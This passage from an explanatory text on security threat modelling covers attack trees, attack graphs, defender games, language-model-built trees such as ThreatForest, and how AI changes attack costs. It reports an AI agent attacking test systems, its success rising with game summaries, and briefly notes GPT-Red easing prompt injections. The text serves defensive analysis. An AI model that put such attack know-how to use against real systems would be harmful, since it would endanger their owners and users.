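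Choi and colleagues instead calculate a value for each state, which is higher the sooner the attacker can expect to reach the target from there. The target has a value of 1. For any other state s, the calculation amounts to:

V(s) = γ × the largest, over all actions a, of [α × V(state after a) + (1 − α) × N(s)]

N(s) is the average value of the next state if the car behaves normally, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes slower attacks worth less. The result is a policy, a list of the best action to attempt in every state.

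The car's normal behaviour also matters. If it tends to brake for obstacles, the attacker may only have to make its camera detect a minor one. If it tends to drive around them, that attack fails, and the attacker has to fake something that blocks several lanes.

The method assumes that the attacker knows all the states and probabilities, which few real attackers would. It also ignores attacks that go wrong and make the car do some third thing. The paper describes work in progress and reports no tests on real vehicles, so it shows that this dependence can exist but not how much it matters in practice. An analyst could draw a separate tree for each state if the system has only a few, or use a calculation like this to set the probability of a single leaf if it has many.

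### Attack graphs and games

When several routes in an attack lead to the same point, a tree has to repeat the rest of the attack under each route, while an attack graph can show it once. Graphs can also be easier to use. In the study by Lallie and colleagues, participants did better with attack graphs than with fault trees.

Neither a graph nor a tree shows a defender who responds during an attack, but a game theory model can. Suppose the owner of the booking service has time each day to review either the agent's outgoing emails or the server's login records. A review always stops the attack it covers. Without one, an attack through the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and an attack on the server 60 per cent. If the owner reviews the same thing every day, the attacker will choose the other route, succeeding 60 per cent of the time if the owner always reviews the emails and 90 per cent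 if the owner always reviews the login records.

The owner does better by choosing at random. If p is the probability of reviewing the emails, the two attacks are equally good for the attacker when:

0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.6 × p

This gives p = 0.6, and either attack then succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. A tree that assumes fixed defences would not show the benefit of being unpredictable.

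*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) combines a game of this kind with an attack graph built by a language model. An AI agent attacks a test system, and the language model turns the agent's log into the graph. In the game, the attacker is already somewhere in the network and moves towards a target while the defender inspects one point at a time. In five exercises, the graphs had 6 to 15 points and matched 70 to 90 per cent of the points in experts' graphs. The language model built them 60 to 245 times as fast as the experts built theirs.

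The researchers, who were testing their own system, then gave the attacking agent a short summary of the game's results. Over 44 runs against a software flaw from 2014, the summary raised the agent's success rate from 20 to 42.9 per cent. This shows that the graph was useful to that agent, but not that it was complete. A log contains only what the agent tried or noticed, so an attack the agent never considered will probably be missing from the graph. The graph also uses measures of effort like the number of messages the agent needed, which may be a poor guide to the effort a human attacker would need.

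Games can also cover a whole network. *ADAPT* (Lei, Ge and Zhu, 2024) models a hospital where an attacker enters through a web server and tries to reach the server that stores and trains its AI models. Each machine has its own small game between attacker and defender. The value of winning one depends on where the attacker can go next, so the method alternates between recalculating the small games and the movements between machines until the results stop changing. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their library of known weaknesses may be incomplete. A game also needs a payoff for each side at every outcome, so the analyst has more values to guess.

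### Trees written by language models

A language model can also write the tree itself. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *ThreatForest*, describe a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's code, lists threats and draws an attack tree for each. It then matches every step to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and suggests defences. They tested it on seven sample applications, including a chatbot, and compared it with a single request to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5:

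| Average result | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Quality of the threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of the trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steps matched to a suitable technique | 29% | 63% |
| Quality of the suggested defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

On the quality scale, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. ThreatForest produced far more steps, but the single request scored higher on every quality measure except the one for trees. ThreatForest matched steps to techniques by how similar their wording was, which often failed. For one threat to the chatbot, the first step was that an insider already had permission to use the database, but ThreatForest matched it to a technique for running code.

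Three language-model raters gave the scores, and a fourth model could lower them but not raise them. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that models may share blind spots with the model that wrote the trees. They planned a review by human experts, but the published scores do not depend on it. Nobody compared the trees with a list of attacks known to work, so the study doesn't show how many important branches were missing. ThreatForest listed exactly 12 threats for every application, which suggests the number came from the system's design rather than the applications.

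The system also assigns each step a probability of success. It bases this partly on how closely the step's wording resembles that of a catalogue technique, although the raters rejected 71 per cent of those matches. The probability isn't based on how often such attacks succeed, even though it looks precise. Because ThreatForest draws each tree separately, it cannot allow for one stolen account serving two threats.

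Models newer than Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) may write better trees. Even with Sonnet 4.5, a few dollars is a low price for a second list of branches to check against one's own. The main burden may be checking the branches. Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment in which people separate real threats from invented ones, with or without a language model's advice, and tried it out on 41 students. One of the invented threats is that an outsider with no privileges can add code to a GitHub project, which the project's protection rules would prevent. If a false branch like this looks cheap, it lowers the value at the root, and the owner may spend money defending against an attack that cannot happen.

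### Prices that change

Schneier noted in 1999 that leaf values change as attacks become easier, and AI is now quickly making some attacks easier. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

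That difference affects some routes more than others. To use an unknown flaw, an attacker has to find it and then exploit it, so the two steps belong under an AND node. Suppose finding the flaw costs $20,000 and exploiting it costs $10,000. If AI cuts the cost of exploiting it to $1,000, the total falls from $30,000 to $21,000, or by 30 per cent. If the flaw is already public, the attacker pays only to exploit it, so the cost falls by 90 per cent. The percentage fall is therefore greatest for systems that nobody has updated, like the face-recognition device whose security patches were years old.

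AI can help defenders to repair flaws faster as well. Whether this is enough depends on timing. If owners install a fix R days after a flaw becomes public, and attackers have a working attack after E days, the system is exposed for:

max(0, R − E) days

If R is 30 and E is 20, the system is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts R to 15 and E to 1, it is exposed for 14 days, even though the owner now works twice as fast. Defenders gain more if they find and fix the flaw before anyone else knows about it, which was the purpose of giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. But devices whose owners never install the fix stay exposed, however early it is written.

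AI may affect other routes less, or make them either easier or harder. It does little to help someone slip through a door behind an employee. It makes prompt injections easier to write, as OpenAI's GPT-Red showed, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to make its next model harder to fool. An analyst who updates only the network leaves may therefore rank the routes incorrectly.

Advances in breaking encryption can make a sound conclusion outdated. When Schneier concluded in 1999 that the length of a PGP user's RSA key hardly mattered, the choice was between 1024 and 2048 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number in September 2026. The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre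 GPUs could now attack 1024-bit keys.

Schneier was right that stealing the passphrase was cheaper than breaking the cipher for an attacker who wanted to read an email in 1999, and it probably still is. But an attacker who recorded encrypted messages then and never had access to either computer had to wait for breaking the cipher to become cheaper. The longer key was therefore worth having for a message that had to stay secret for 30 years. An analyst should record how long the system's secrets need to last, as well as the date of each leaf value.

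### Harm without an attacker

A tree that starts from an attacker's goal leaves out harm that nobody intends, such as the booking agent cancelling paid bookings by mistake. One remedy is to choose a different root. Shostack mentions that some trees start from a harmful state instead of a goal, and the election team built a separate tree for technical failure. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis* cites work by Kumar and Stoelinga that combines fault trees with attack trees, so that accidents and attacks can appear together.

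Cost is no longer a suitable measure for such a tree, because nobody pays for an accident. Entering it as zero would make the whole root zero, as if an attacker could cause the harm for nothing. Probabilities over a fixed period work better. Suppose that in one year the chance of losing the bookings is 1 per cent from an attack and 10 per cent from a mistake, and that the two are independent. The total is:

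1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9 per cent

Preventing every attack would only reduce this to 10 per cent, while halving the chance of a mistake would reduce it to about 6 per cent. The analyst still needs to know the cost of each attack to predict which one an attacker would choose.

An accident can also complete part of an attack, as when LiteLLM published its master key by mistake in May 2026. In a tree drawn that April, the leaf for stealing the key might have been marked as difficult. After the mistake, an attacker only had to find the published copy.
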